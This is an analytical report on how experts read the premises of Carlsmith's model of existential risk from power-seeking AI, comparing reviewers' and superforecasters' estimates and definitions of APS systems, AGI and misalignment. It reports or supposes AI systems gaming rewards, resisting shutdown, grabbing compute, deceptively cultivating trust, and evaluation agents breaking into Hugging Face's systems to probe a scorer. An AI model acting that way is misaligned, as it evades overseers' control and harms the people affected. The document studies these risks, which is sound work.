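# How experts read the terms in AI risk models, and what that does to their estimates

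## Risk models, their variables and the numbers experts have supplied

A quantitative risk model of AI catastrophe splits one large question, such as whether humanity will lose control of its future to AI systems, into smaller events and assigns a probability to each. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate these probabilities, so people have to estimate them. A modeller writes the events down, asks experts how likely each one is, and combines the answers into an overall figure. Researchers call this questioning elicitation when it is planned. An unusually well-documented example of such a model is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and first made public in April 2021. He set out an argument in six premises and assigned a probability to each, and other people have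 since given their own probabilities for the same six.

Those numbers differ enormously. The third premise is roughly that safe versions of a certain powerful kind of AI system will be much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look worth deploying. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave it 75%, while David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave it 0.1%. Thorstad may simply find the premise very unlikely, as he complained that the report lacked a positive argument for expecting AI systems to seek power. But he also asked for more clarity about what "agentic planning" is and how much "strategic awareness" a system needs, and both phrases are part of the definition of the systems in question. So he and Kokotajlo may disagree about the same event, or they may have estimated the probability of two different events, and we cannot tell which from the figures alone.

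Anyone who uses the figures needs to know whether the experts had the same event in mind. If they didn't, a foundation that averages 75% and 0.1% gets about 38%, which doesn't estimate the probability of either event. A researcher who wants to settle the dispute will look for evidence about how AI training works, which is useful if the experts disagree about AI training but wastes a year if they disagree about what a phrase means. Two experts who both write 50% can also appear to agree when one is picturing a far worse event than the other.

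### Nodes, conditional probabilities and chains

Each event in a risk model that has a number attached is a node, or variable. An expert's reading of a node is the event she thinks its wording describes. A loosely worded node can have about as many readings as there are experts interpreting it.

Most of the nodes in Carlsmith's model carry conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event assuming another has occurred. His second premise concerns only futures in which the first came true, so an expert who thinks the first very unlikely must still assume it happened when estimating the second. Changing the condition can change the estimate even when the wording of the premise stays the same. In an appendix, Carlsmith rebuilt his argument with three premises instead of six, leaving out the one about incentives to build the systems, and his figure for the difficulty of making them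 safe fell from 40% to 35%. He reasoned that without strong incentives to build such systems, a dangerous one would less often look attractive enough to deploy.

To get the probability that all six premises hold, one multiplies along the chain:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whether or not the premises are independent, provided that each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises. Because of this conditioning, someone with their own idea of the relevant AI system at premise one carries that idea through the other five.

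### The six premises

All six have 2070 as their deadline. In plainer words than Carlsmith's, with the short names that he and his reviewers use and his original figures, they are:

1. **Timelines, 65%.** It will become possible and financially feasible to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems. The letters stand for *advanced* capability (the system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion), agentic *planning* (it makes and carries out plans on the basis of a model of the world) and *strategic* awareness (the model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power over humans would bring about).
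2. **Incentives, 80%.** There will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith's other 20% is mostly for worlds where collections of specialised systems do the work instead.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** A PS-misaligned system is one that seeks power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives, and "practically" restricts this to the inputs that the system will in fact meet. The premise is that APS systems free of this fault in practice will be much harder to develop than APS systems that have it but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
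4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways and do serious harm by it: "say", more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith equates this to about six Hurricane Katrinas.
5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely describes as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

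The running product falls from 65% to 52% after the second premise, then to 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't meet one of the premises, such as one caused by a system that does not quite qualify as APS. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures in it for the separate premises, so people still compare their own estimates with the original six.

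When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for each premise, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day. He also doubted that the premises were precise enough for the kind of forecasting done in prediction markets. He invited others to write more precise versions, but warned that too much precision can exclude scenarios that ought to count. In a footnote he conceded that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". He defended the premises on the grounds that a single reader can keep her interpretation consistent throughout, and that the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 seemed less ambiguous than the steps leading up to it. That defence works for a reader who only wants to sort out her own views, but not for someone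 comparing the estimates of thirty readers. Carlsmith and his employer soon used the premises to make such comparisons.

Even a careful paraphrase of a premise can change the event that experts are estimating. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists its claims beside Carlsmith's premises in a table, with a caution that the two are "not identical". One of Carlsmith's premises compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, while the matching claim in the review is that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. An expert could reasonably give the review's claim 95% and Carlsmith's premise 30%, because a few misaligned systems would make the first true, while the second requires a large gap in difficulty.

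### Who answered, and how

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and in December 2021 Carlsmith published the reviews of those who agreed. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) lists twelve reviewers, including two added later: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, Thorstad, David Wallace, and two who are anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Each reviewer wrote comments and, with some exceptions, gave a probability for each premise and one for the argument as a whole. The reviewers were hand-picked critics, several of them philosophers and several already deeply familiar with the subject, so the spread of their answers doesn't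 represent the spread of opinion in any wider profession.

The second set came from superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for the superforecasters' reviews. In September 2022 Good Judgment collected answers from 21 of them, ten with AI expertise and eleven without, each working alone on a survey much like the earlier reviewers' survey. It added one question about whether multiplying the probabilities of many premises had moved the respondent's total away from the figure she would have given directly. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Some additional superforecasters also gave their judgments there. Good Judgment reopened the questions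 for a last round of updates in May 2023.

The table gives the range among the twelve reviewers and the superforecasters' medians from both stages.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 (median) | Superforecaster team, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% | 90% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
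| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% | 95% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | over 77% | 0.3% | 1% |

The premise rows leave out some answers that are missing, combined or unclear. Soares, who calls 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, did not answer most of the premises as Carlsmith had written them. He gave 85% for timelines, then 95% for something like alignment difficulty, conditional on timelines only, and then 95% for everything from there to existential catastrophe in one step. He therefore has no separate figures for incentives, high-impact failures, disempowerment or catastrophe. Wallace left catastrophe blank. The anonymous computer scientist left alignment difficulty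 blank and mostly gave bounds instead of figures. The review is unclear about whether the answer for timelines is "above 99%" or "above 0.99%". The same reviewer put catastrophe far below 0.1%, and the published spreadsheet includes a query about whether the premise was misinterpreted.

Carlsmith also edited some of the superforecasters' cells. One superforecaster supplied two complete sets of forecasts, for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. For another, the original data had 0.01% in several places where Carlsmith thought the written review supported something else, so he replaced those figures with "No answer", "Less than .5%" and, for catastrophe, "<.5% or 5%". A third gave an overall probability of "20% or around 0%".

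The bottom row is also not the product of the rows above it. The columns of lowest and highest estimates each combine answers from different people, the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products, and the experts could give an overall figure that differed from the product of their own answers. Kokotajlo's six answers, for instance, multiply to about 44%, but he put the total at 65%.

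This report uses these estimates, made between 2021 and 2023, as examples of how people read a question, not as current estimates of the risk. Carlsmith's own overall estimate had at least doubled before the first superforecaster answered.

Good Judgment also separately asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By May 2023, their median probability that AGI would exist by 2070 was 40%. In the same round, their median probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 was 80%. The two estimates are consistent, because the terms have different definitions and something can be feasible without existing. But many people would use "AGI" and "APS system" to mean much the same thing in conversation, so someone could quote either median as the superforecasters' view on "advanced AI by 2070", even though one is twice the other.

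### Kinds of loose wording

A question can be unclear in several ways. Ecologists ran into this problem early, because conservation law depends on words like "endangered". *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates epistemic uncertainty, which concerns determinate facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language people use to describe them. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not linguistic uncertainty. Of the kinds of linguistic uncertainty it lists, four appear in Carlsmith's premises.

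A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning and it is not clear which one applies. "Incentives" in the second premise is an example. It could mean that people want AI systems to plan and to understand power, or that people want something else, such as a good automated engineer, and the planning comes with it. Carlsmith intends the broader sense and explains it in a footnote about furniture. If people will buy tables, and a firm can make only flammable ones, then the firm has an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. A reviewer who skipped the footnote could easily answer a narrower question.

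When a term is vague, by contrast, everyone has the same meaning in mind, but there are borderline cases. The third premise requires that safe systems be "much harder" to develop. They are much harder if they take ten times as long and not if they take 5% longer, but 50% longer is a borderline case. Two experts could agree on exactly how much longer safe systems take and still give opposite answers about whether they are "much harder" to develop.

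A context-dependent phrase, such as "financially feasible" in the first premise, would be clear enough if someone specified the setting, but nobody has. A system that costs $500 billion to build might be feasible for a superpower that thinks its survival is at stake, but not for a company with shareholders. An expert who pictures a government will give an earlier date than one who pictures a start-up, even if both expect the same costs over time.

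A statement is underspecified when it leaves out detail that the answer depends on. The fourth premise doesn't define damage, though its $1 trillion figure makes it look like the most precise of the six. It leaves open whether deaths count, and at what dollar value, and whether lost output counts as well as destroyed property. The exact threshold helps little if two people include different losses in their totals.

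The faults need different repairs. Choosing one of a term's two senses doesn't settle borderline cases, and a numerical cut-off doesn't supply missing context. A modeller who responds to every complaint about clarity by adding a number will fix the vagueness but may leave the other faults in place.

### Three sources of divergence

Unclear wording is only one reason two experts give very different estimates, and they may still disagree in substance when the terms are unclear. Johansen and Rausand (2015), in *Ambiguity in risk assessment*, make a related point about risk analysis generally. They want analysts to separate linguistic, contextual and normative ambiguity, the last of which concerns values. When experts answer Carlsmith's premises differently, it is useful to distinguish between reading a premise differently, holding a different belief about the same event, and valuing the same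 outcome differently.

The computer scientist seems to have read the question about catastrophe differently from the other reviewers. It asks how likely an existential catastrophe is if humanity has been permanently disempowered, and every other reviewer who answered it gave at least 50%. The computer scientist's answer was far below 0.1%. Taken literally, this means the reviewer is almost certain that humanity can permanently lose control of its future without this being an existential catastrophe. Someone could hold that view, but it seems more likely that the reviewer ignored the condition and estimated the overall probability of existential catastrophe, and so answered a different question.

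Kokotajlo's estimate for high-impact failures is 90% and the anonymous software engineer's is 10%, and the gap seems to come mostly from different beliefs about what will happen rather than different readings of the term. Both considered warning shots, which are early, smaller failures that might alarm people into fixing the problem. The engineer was optimistic that warning shots and feedback from them would prevent a really damaging failure. Kokotajlo saw many ways in which suitable warning shots might never come, and doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. They may also have had slightly different harms in mind, but no definition of "high-impact" would reconcile their estimates, because they disagree about what governments and companies will do when something goes wrong.

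Differences in values show most clearly in the estimates for the last premise, that disempowering people would be a catastrophe. Tarsney gave it 80%, partly because he found it plausible that, in the futures where AI systems disempower people, people should have handed them the power anyway. He and Carlsmith could agree on every event in such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this premise substantially a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to the superforecasters' median of 40%.

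A rough way to distinguish differences in reading, belief and values is to describe one future in full detail and show it to two experts. If they agree on what happened and how good or bad it is, but disagree on whether the premise came true, they have different readings. If they agree on all of this but give that future different odds, they have different beliefs. The test is harder to apply to the sixth premise because the definition of "existential catastrophe" includes a value judgment, so a difference in values also appears as a disagreement about whether the premise came true. This may explain why the superforecasters' first answers on that premise were so divided. Of the twenty who gave a usable figure, nine were at 95% or above and four were at 10% or below. People estimating the same uncertain quantity do not usually split like that, but a group with different values could, as could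 a group in which some members had ignored the condition.

A single estimate can also combine a prediction with a value judgment. Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50%, partly because he expected uncorrected AI systems to have values only subtly different from human ones, and partly because he thought those values might be better than human values anyway. He did not state how much the prediction and the judgment each contributed.

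## What counts as an advanced planning system

An APS system has to meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, but the natural shorthand, "advanced planning system", leaves out strategic awareness. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat a champion Go player in 2016. It is advanced and it plans, so if the shorthand were the definition, AlphaGo would qualify, and the timelines premise would have come true five years before Carlsmith published it. He excludes AlphaGo because it has no model of anything beyond the Go board.

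Other paraphrases omit other parts of the definition. An online bibliography's abstract of Lifland's *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2022) expands "APS" as "advanced planning and strategically aware". "Advanced" then seems to describe the planning, and the system no longer has to outperform people at important tasks. Some readers skip the definition altogether. *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* used the term "APS-AI" and linked it to Carlsmith's definition, but one commenter admitted to searching the page for the acronym and never reading the list of properties.

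Careful writers also change the event being estimated. The capability claim in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* is that some systems will perform many important tasks "at or above human level", while Carlsmith requires them to outperform the best humans. The review also replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training or deployment. A system could know that it is in training without knowing what it would gain by controlling a data centre.

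### The three conditions

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in "today's world", but Carlsmith doesn't say how many tasks are required. If one is enough, a program that hacks better than any human qualifies even if it can't run a small business. He adds that the system, which may consist of many smaller ones working together, should be able to automate the tasks almost fully. This is harder than outperforming the best humans, because a program might find software flaws faster than anyone and still need a person to choose targets and deal with surprises.

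The phrase "today's world" is also hard to apply to future systems because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, the skills that bring power can change a great deal with technology and society. An expert thinking about 2060 has to decide whether to judge a system by what its skills would achieve then or by what they would have achieved in 2021.

Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low. He wanted to include any system whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously as a possible route to disempowerment, even if some of those systems would not be very threatening. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Of the more precise thresholds, he prefers a much higher one, met by machines that can, unaided, do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He also lets readers substitute their own more precise definition. A reviewer who adopts his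 preferred threshold is therefore forecasting the automation of nearly all work, while one who keeps the official wording may be forecasting an excellent automated hacker.

Agentic planning requires less than many readers would guess. In Carlsmith's sense, a system plans if it chooses actions that serve its objectives by using a model of what those actions would cause, or if it does something close enough that we could predict its behaviour by assuming so. His standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. He counts AlphaGo, its successors AlphaZero and MuZero, and various self-driving cars, but not thermostats or forest fires. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because its complex strategies might not come from representing long-term consequences. A system that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify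 unless it does so to promote an objective of its own.

Carlsmith also says that an agentic planner need not have long-term objectives or plan in every situation. It can plan a single action and stop, and even a system that only answers questions can count. A reader who pictures an AI system working on its own project for months is therefore picturing much more than the definition requires.

Carlsmith acknowledges that strategic awareness comes in degrees. He describes it loosely with two questions that the system's models should let it answer about as well as humans can: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. He doesn't say which humans he means, and a head of national security would answer the second question better than most people. The system must also use these models to make its plans, so being able to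 discuss power intelligently isn't enough for a chatbot to qualify.

One superforecaster used two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two answers to each question. For timelines, the average was 91.5%. Because neither answer could exceed 100%, the lower one was at least 83%, so the choice of definition changed the estimate by at most 17 percentage points. For disempowerment, the average was 29%, so the two answers could have been identical or as far apart as 0% and 58%. The definition therefore mattered only modestly for this forecaster's timelines estimate, but may have mattered far more for disempowerment, which comes later in the chain.

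### Readings and beliefs among the reviewers

Like Thorstad, Lifland and Garfinkel asked for more clarity about the definition. Lifland asked what strategic awareness is, and Garfinkel asked what role planning plays in the argument. After he and Carlsmith had exchanged written comments, Garfinkel said they still didn't understand each other's views on what planning capabilities are and why they matter for risk.

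These three gave different figures for timelines, however. Thorstad gave 75%, close to Kokotajlo's 77%, although the two are far apart on alignment difficulty. Lifland gave 65%, the same as Carlsmith. Garfinkel gave 30%, but the first objection in Carlsmith's summary of his review is that he expects progress to take longer, which is a belief about AI research rather than a reading of "APS".

Wallace's 10% also seems to reflect a belief about AI development. He expects longer timelines, and he suspects that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system at all. If he is right, researchers must solve a hard scientific problem before they can build one. Kokotajlo, by contrast, gave a median date of 2030. A stricter definition might bring their estimates a little closer, but they would still disagree about how much researchers have left to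 discover.

The anonymous computer scientist was hesitant about the definition and seems to have answered "above 99%". It is hard to be that sure of anything half a century away, so this reviewer may have had in mind a machine that almost exists already. The same reviewer put disempowerment far below 1%, which would make sense if the machine was fairly weak. But someone who expected very fast progress and very effective safeguards could give the same two answers. The reviewer's first figure is also unclear. If it is really "above 0.99%", it is compatible with Wallace's 10%, so the largest gap between estimates on this premise is not a reliable basis for conclusions.

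The superforecasters' first answers allow a rough check on how much their readings mattered. Their timelines estimates ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with five people at 20% or below and nine at 80% or above. If the low group had pictured very powerful systems and the high group weaker ones, the low group should have given higher probabilities to high-impact failures, since more powerful systems can do more harm. Its median for that premise was instead 5%, against 30% in the high group. On disempowerment, the low group's median was slightly higher, at 20% against 15%. The groups are too small for these medians to prove much, and someone sceptical about AI in general might give low answers everywhere, which would hide the effect of a strict reading. But the medians give no clear sign that different ideas of an APS system caused most of the spread in timelines.

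Thorstad's later work suggests that his 0.1% for alignment difficulty also rests largely on a belief. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power because power is useful for most goals. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. His earlier request for clarity still matters, because how likely someone finds the claim will depend partly on which planners they have in mind. It is not credible for AlphaGo but much more plausible for a system with lasting aims and a broad knowledge of the world.

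### APS systems, AGI and transformative AI

Carlsmith's term is one of several for powerful AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly meet that definition, but Carlsmith avoids the term because he is trying to forecast such a transition. Using "transformative AI" in his first premise would assume part of his conclusion.

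High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) usually means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is close to the threshold that Carlsmith favours but doesn't require. AGI is the least settled of these terms. Carlsmith notes that it can refer to human-level performance, a human-like ability to learn, or a method of building systems, and that some people seem to mean little more than "the big AI thing".

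Organisations that run forecasts and essay contests have had to be more specific. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, from a now-defunct philanthropic fund, describes AGI as a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, though each job may need a different program. Open Philanthropy (2023) called AGI "notoriously thorny" to define, and settled for AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* includes physical work and any new tasks that may arise in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considers only non-physical work.

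| Term | What the AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS system (Carlsmith) | Beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, while planning with strategic awareness | Not required | Building it must be "financially feasible" |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Bring about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, or a bigger one | Not specified | None |
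| HLMI | Do every task better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*) | Do any job that a human can do | Included in "any job" | $25 an hour |
| AGI (Open Philanthropy) | Learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks quickly and affordably | Not specified | Roughly human cost |
| AGI (Epoch AI) | Substitute for humans in all labour tasks | Included | None stated |
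| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | Excluded | Five times the cost of human labour |

The same system can count as AGI under one of the four definitions but not under another. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $300 an hour to run and replaces a human who costs $100. That is within the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit but twelve times the Future Fund's limit.

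Researchers also disagree about the order in which APS systems, AGI and transformative AI will arrive. The question came up at a 2023 workshop where the builders of a software model that follows Carlsmith's premises discussed the model with research fellows. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI. He thinks they may even come before AGI as the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett defines it, roughly a system that passes a demanding Turing test and matches humans on enough intellectual tasks. Barnett expects AGI first and transformative AI later, with APS systems arriving between them or together with transformative AI.

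The participants considered a system with human-level performance on every task that takes less than a minute of thought. Such a system might be AGI on some definitions, yet be useless at outmanoeuvring a government. Another system might be superb at hacking and strategy but unable to do most ordinary jobs, so it would count as APS but not as AGI. Transformative AI also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology, what governments permit and whether factories can keep up. Two people with the same expectations about AI research could therefore expect transformative AI one year or thirty years after APS systems, because they disagree about how much a very capable system can achieve in a slow-moving economy.

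A forecast for one of these terms is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of another. To convert a date for AGI into a date for APS systems, a forecaster has to estimate which abilities a takeover requires and whether AGI would have them. Most published forecasts concern AGI, often because they track performance on tests, and the workshop participants worried that people would start from those dates and adjust them too little. The participants also wanted to split "advanced capability" into skills that researchers could measure, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda, but they disagreed about which skills matter most. A commenter on the discussion argued that APS is a better term than AGI because, though also vague, it at least identifies the part of advanced AI that matters for existential risk.

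Carlsmith's own 65% involves this sort of conversion, because the figures he cites in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* are forecasts of other things. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model gave a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2038 for the first AGI. He also cites a survey of AI experts whose figures for 2066 fell from above 30% to as low as 3% when the question changed from machines doing every task to the full automation of labour. Carlsmith doesn't explain how he got from any of these to a probability for APS systems. His 65% may be reasonable, but it happens to match Cotra's figure for a different event.

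Forecasters from the same group can give different dates for different milestones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition held in 2022. They gave a 50% chance by 2060 of "advanced AI", a single system that meets several criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. They gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would do so by 2100. A crude linear interpolation between those two figures reaches 50% in the late 2070s, which suggests a gap of more than fifteen years between the two milestones.

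### The superforecasters' 80% and 40%

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, compared with 80% for APS systems. The AGI question used the $25-an-hour definition. The APS question is easier to satisfy for two reasons. It requires only that the systems be feasible, not that they exist, and an APS system can be very bad at most human jobs, while AGI must be able to do any of them. However, an APS system must be able to plan and understand power, which the definition of AGI doesn't mention.

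For a single forecaster with consistent beliefs, the two figures set a minimum on a third probability:

P(APS feasible, no AGI) ≥ P(APS feasible) − P(AGI) = 80% − 40% = 40%

Someone who gave both answers would have to assign at least a 40% probability to a future in which people could build APS systems by 2070 but AGI did not exist. If she also thought that AGI would always make APS systems feasible, the probability would be exactly 40%, half of what she assigns to APS systems being feasible at all. These futures matter a great deal for Carlsmith's argument because the systems in them could be dangerous without being able to do every job. Using her AGI forecast for Carlsmith's first premise would leave out all of these futures.

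The figures are group medians, though, and the inequality need not hold for medians. Each is the median of people's latest forecasts as of May 2023, so some answers may be older. Different people may also have answered the two questions. The first-round rows of the published spreadsheet contain no individual answers about AGI, so we cannot pair each person's APS forecast with their AGI forecast. Because the questions differ in several ways, we cannot tell how much of the 40-point gap comes from "feasible" versus "exist" and how much from the breadth of the tasks. We also cannot conclude from the gap that Carlsmith's reviewers misread his definition, since the superforecasters were answering two different questions.

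### Current systems and the labels

By 2026 people could compare the definitions with existing AI agents. If AlphaGo is an agentic planner, agents that carry out long tasks with software tools surely are too. Whether they also have advanced capability depends on how many tasks the definition requires a system to master. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is one of Carlsmith's examples, so if one task is enough, some current systems arguably meet this condition. They may still fail it if a system has to run a whole persuasion campaign.

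Strategic awareness is harder to judge. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An expert could conclude that these agents understood what unauthorised access would do for them and planned accordingly, or that they were trying to understand a test and had no broad picture of power over humans. An expert who reads all three conditions generously should now put the timelines premise close to 100%, because on that reading such a system already exists and is therefore feasible to build. An expert who reads them more strictly can accept every fact in METR's report and still give a much lower figure.

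The same thing happened with the AGI label when OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. *Expansión* still ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, disputed the label.

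Both sides could see the same scores, but definitions of AGI differ. Under Epoch AI's definition, a system that can't do physical work isn't AGI, however well it does on puzzles. Under the Future Fund's, Astra need not do every job itself, since other programs could do the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require physical work, but it does require a judgment about whether a system can do 90% of an accountant's or a lawyer's tasks. In the institute's forecast, a majority of its own panel makes that judgment.

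## What counts as misaligned behavior, and as alignment being hard

Reviewers' estimates for the alignment-difficulty premise ranged from 0.1% to 80%, and each estimate depends on what the reviewer took "PS-misaligned" to mean. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith defines the term in steps, starting from what a system's designers intend. He leaves "intend" vague, but assumes that designers generally don't intend their systems to lie, steal money or resist being shut down.

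Intending something is different from foreseeing it. AlphaGo's designers didn't foresee its every move, but they intended it to play well. A harder case is a company that expects its system to grab power and releases it anyway. Carlsmith counts the power grab as unintended, though he admits this "isn't particularly principled". An expert who thinks people intend whatever they knowingly risk wouldn't count such cases as misaligned behavior. That could lower her risk estimate a good deal, because reckless developers are one of the main reasons Carlsmith gives for expecting trouble.

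### From a bug to a bid for power

Misaligned behaviour, in Carlsmith's sense, is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. A program that is trying to make money on the stock market and buys a share that falls has failed through incompetence, not misalignment. Most ordinary bugs also cause failures of competence. If a coding mistake makes the program misread prices, for example, it is still trying to make money. But if the mistake is in the code that scores the program during training, so that losses are rewarded, the program may become very good at losing money, which is misaligned behaviour.

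Carlsmith has no rigorous method for deciding whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and Garfinkel, in a review, was wary of relying on the notion of "objectives" at all. One rule of thumb is to call a model misaligned if it could have produced what the user wanted, and could tell that the user wanted it, but produced something else. By this rule, the program that bought the wrong share wasn't misaligned, because it wasn't capable of doing better. However, the rule refers to the user's wishes, while Carlsmith's definition refers to the designers' intentions.

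A misaligned system can get an excellent score by gaming its test. One of Carlsmith's examples is a system that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies competent but undesirable behaviour by how much reward it would earn under the original training scheme. It is an outer failure if the reward is high, as with the boat, because the fault is in the scheme, and an inner failure if the reward is low, because the system has learned some other goal. An expert who thinks of misalignment as a system secretly acquiring its own goals may count only inner failures, but Carlsmith counts both.

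The boat is still not PS-misaligned, because misaligned power-seeking requires actively trying to gain or keep power. Carlsmith illustrates this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. People could die, but the system isn't seeking power unless it does something like hack into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resist attempts to take it off the grid.

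Carlsmith expects that APS systems with misaligned plans will seek power by default, but he calls this an empirical claim, not part of the definition. Someone who rejects that claim can expect misaligned APS systems to be very common and PS-misaligned ones to be very rare. If she overlooks the "PS", her estimate will be far higher than her own views support.

Harmful instructions are hard to classify under a definition based on designers' intentions. Suppose a criminal asks an AI system to break into a bank, and it does. If the designers wanted a tool that obeys everyone, the system behaved as intended and is aligned, however bad the result. If they wanted it to refuse, the behaviour was unintended, but it counts as misaligned only if the system recognised the crime and helped anyway, not if the criminal fooled it. Carlsmith's estimate excludes disasters in which AI empowers the wrong people.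 The anonymous computer scientist objected that his framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from human misuse and those from misaligned AI. A reviewer who doesn't accept the separation could easily include some misuse in an estimate that is supposed to exclude it.

A system can also gain a great deal of power by permitted means. It might run a company and spend its large profits on more computing power, all with its owners' approval. This is power-seeking, but it isn't misaligned if the owners intended it. Participants in the 2023 workshop on the software version of Carlsmith's model considered a takeover that starts like this, with people delegating more and more to a superficially aligned system. Whether the early, lawful stage already counts as misaligned depends on the system's motive, which an outside observer might not be able to tell from its behaviour. If the system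 is cultivating its owners' trust so that it can later ignore them, its conduct fits Carlsmith's definition, since his examples of power-seeking include misleading people about its goals and making them more reliant on it.

### Practical and full alignment

A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. Practical PS-alignment requires this only for the inputs the system will actually receive. For example, a system that would seize a weapons network if connected to one can be practically, though not fully, PS-aligned if nobody ever connects it.

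Practical alignment therefore depends on a system's circumstances as well as the system itself. The same software could be practically PS-aligned on an isolated computer and PS-misaligned with internet access. Testers can't fully establish in advance that a system is practically PS-aligned, because that depends on inputs the system hasn't received yet.

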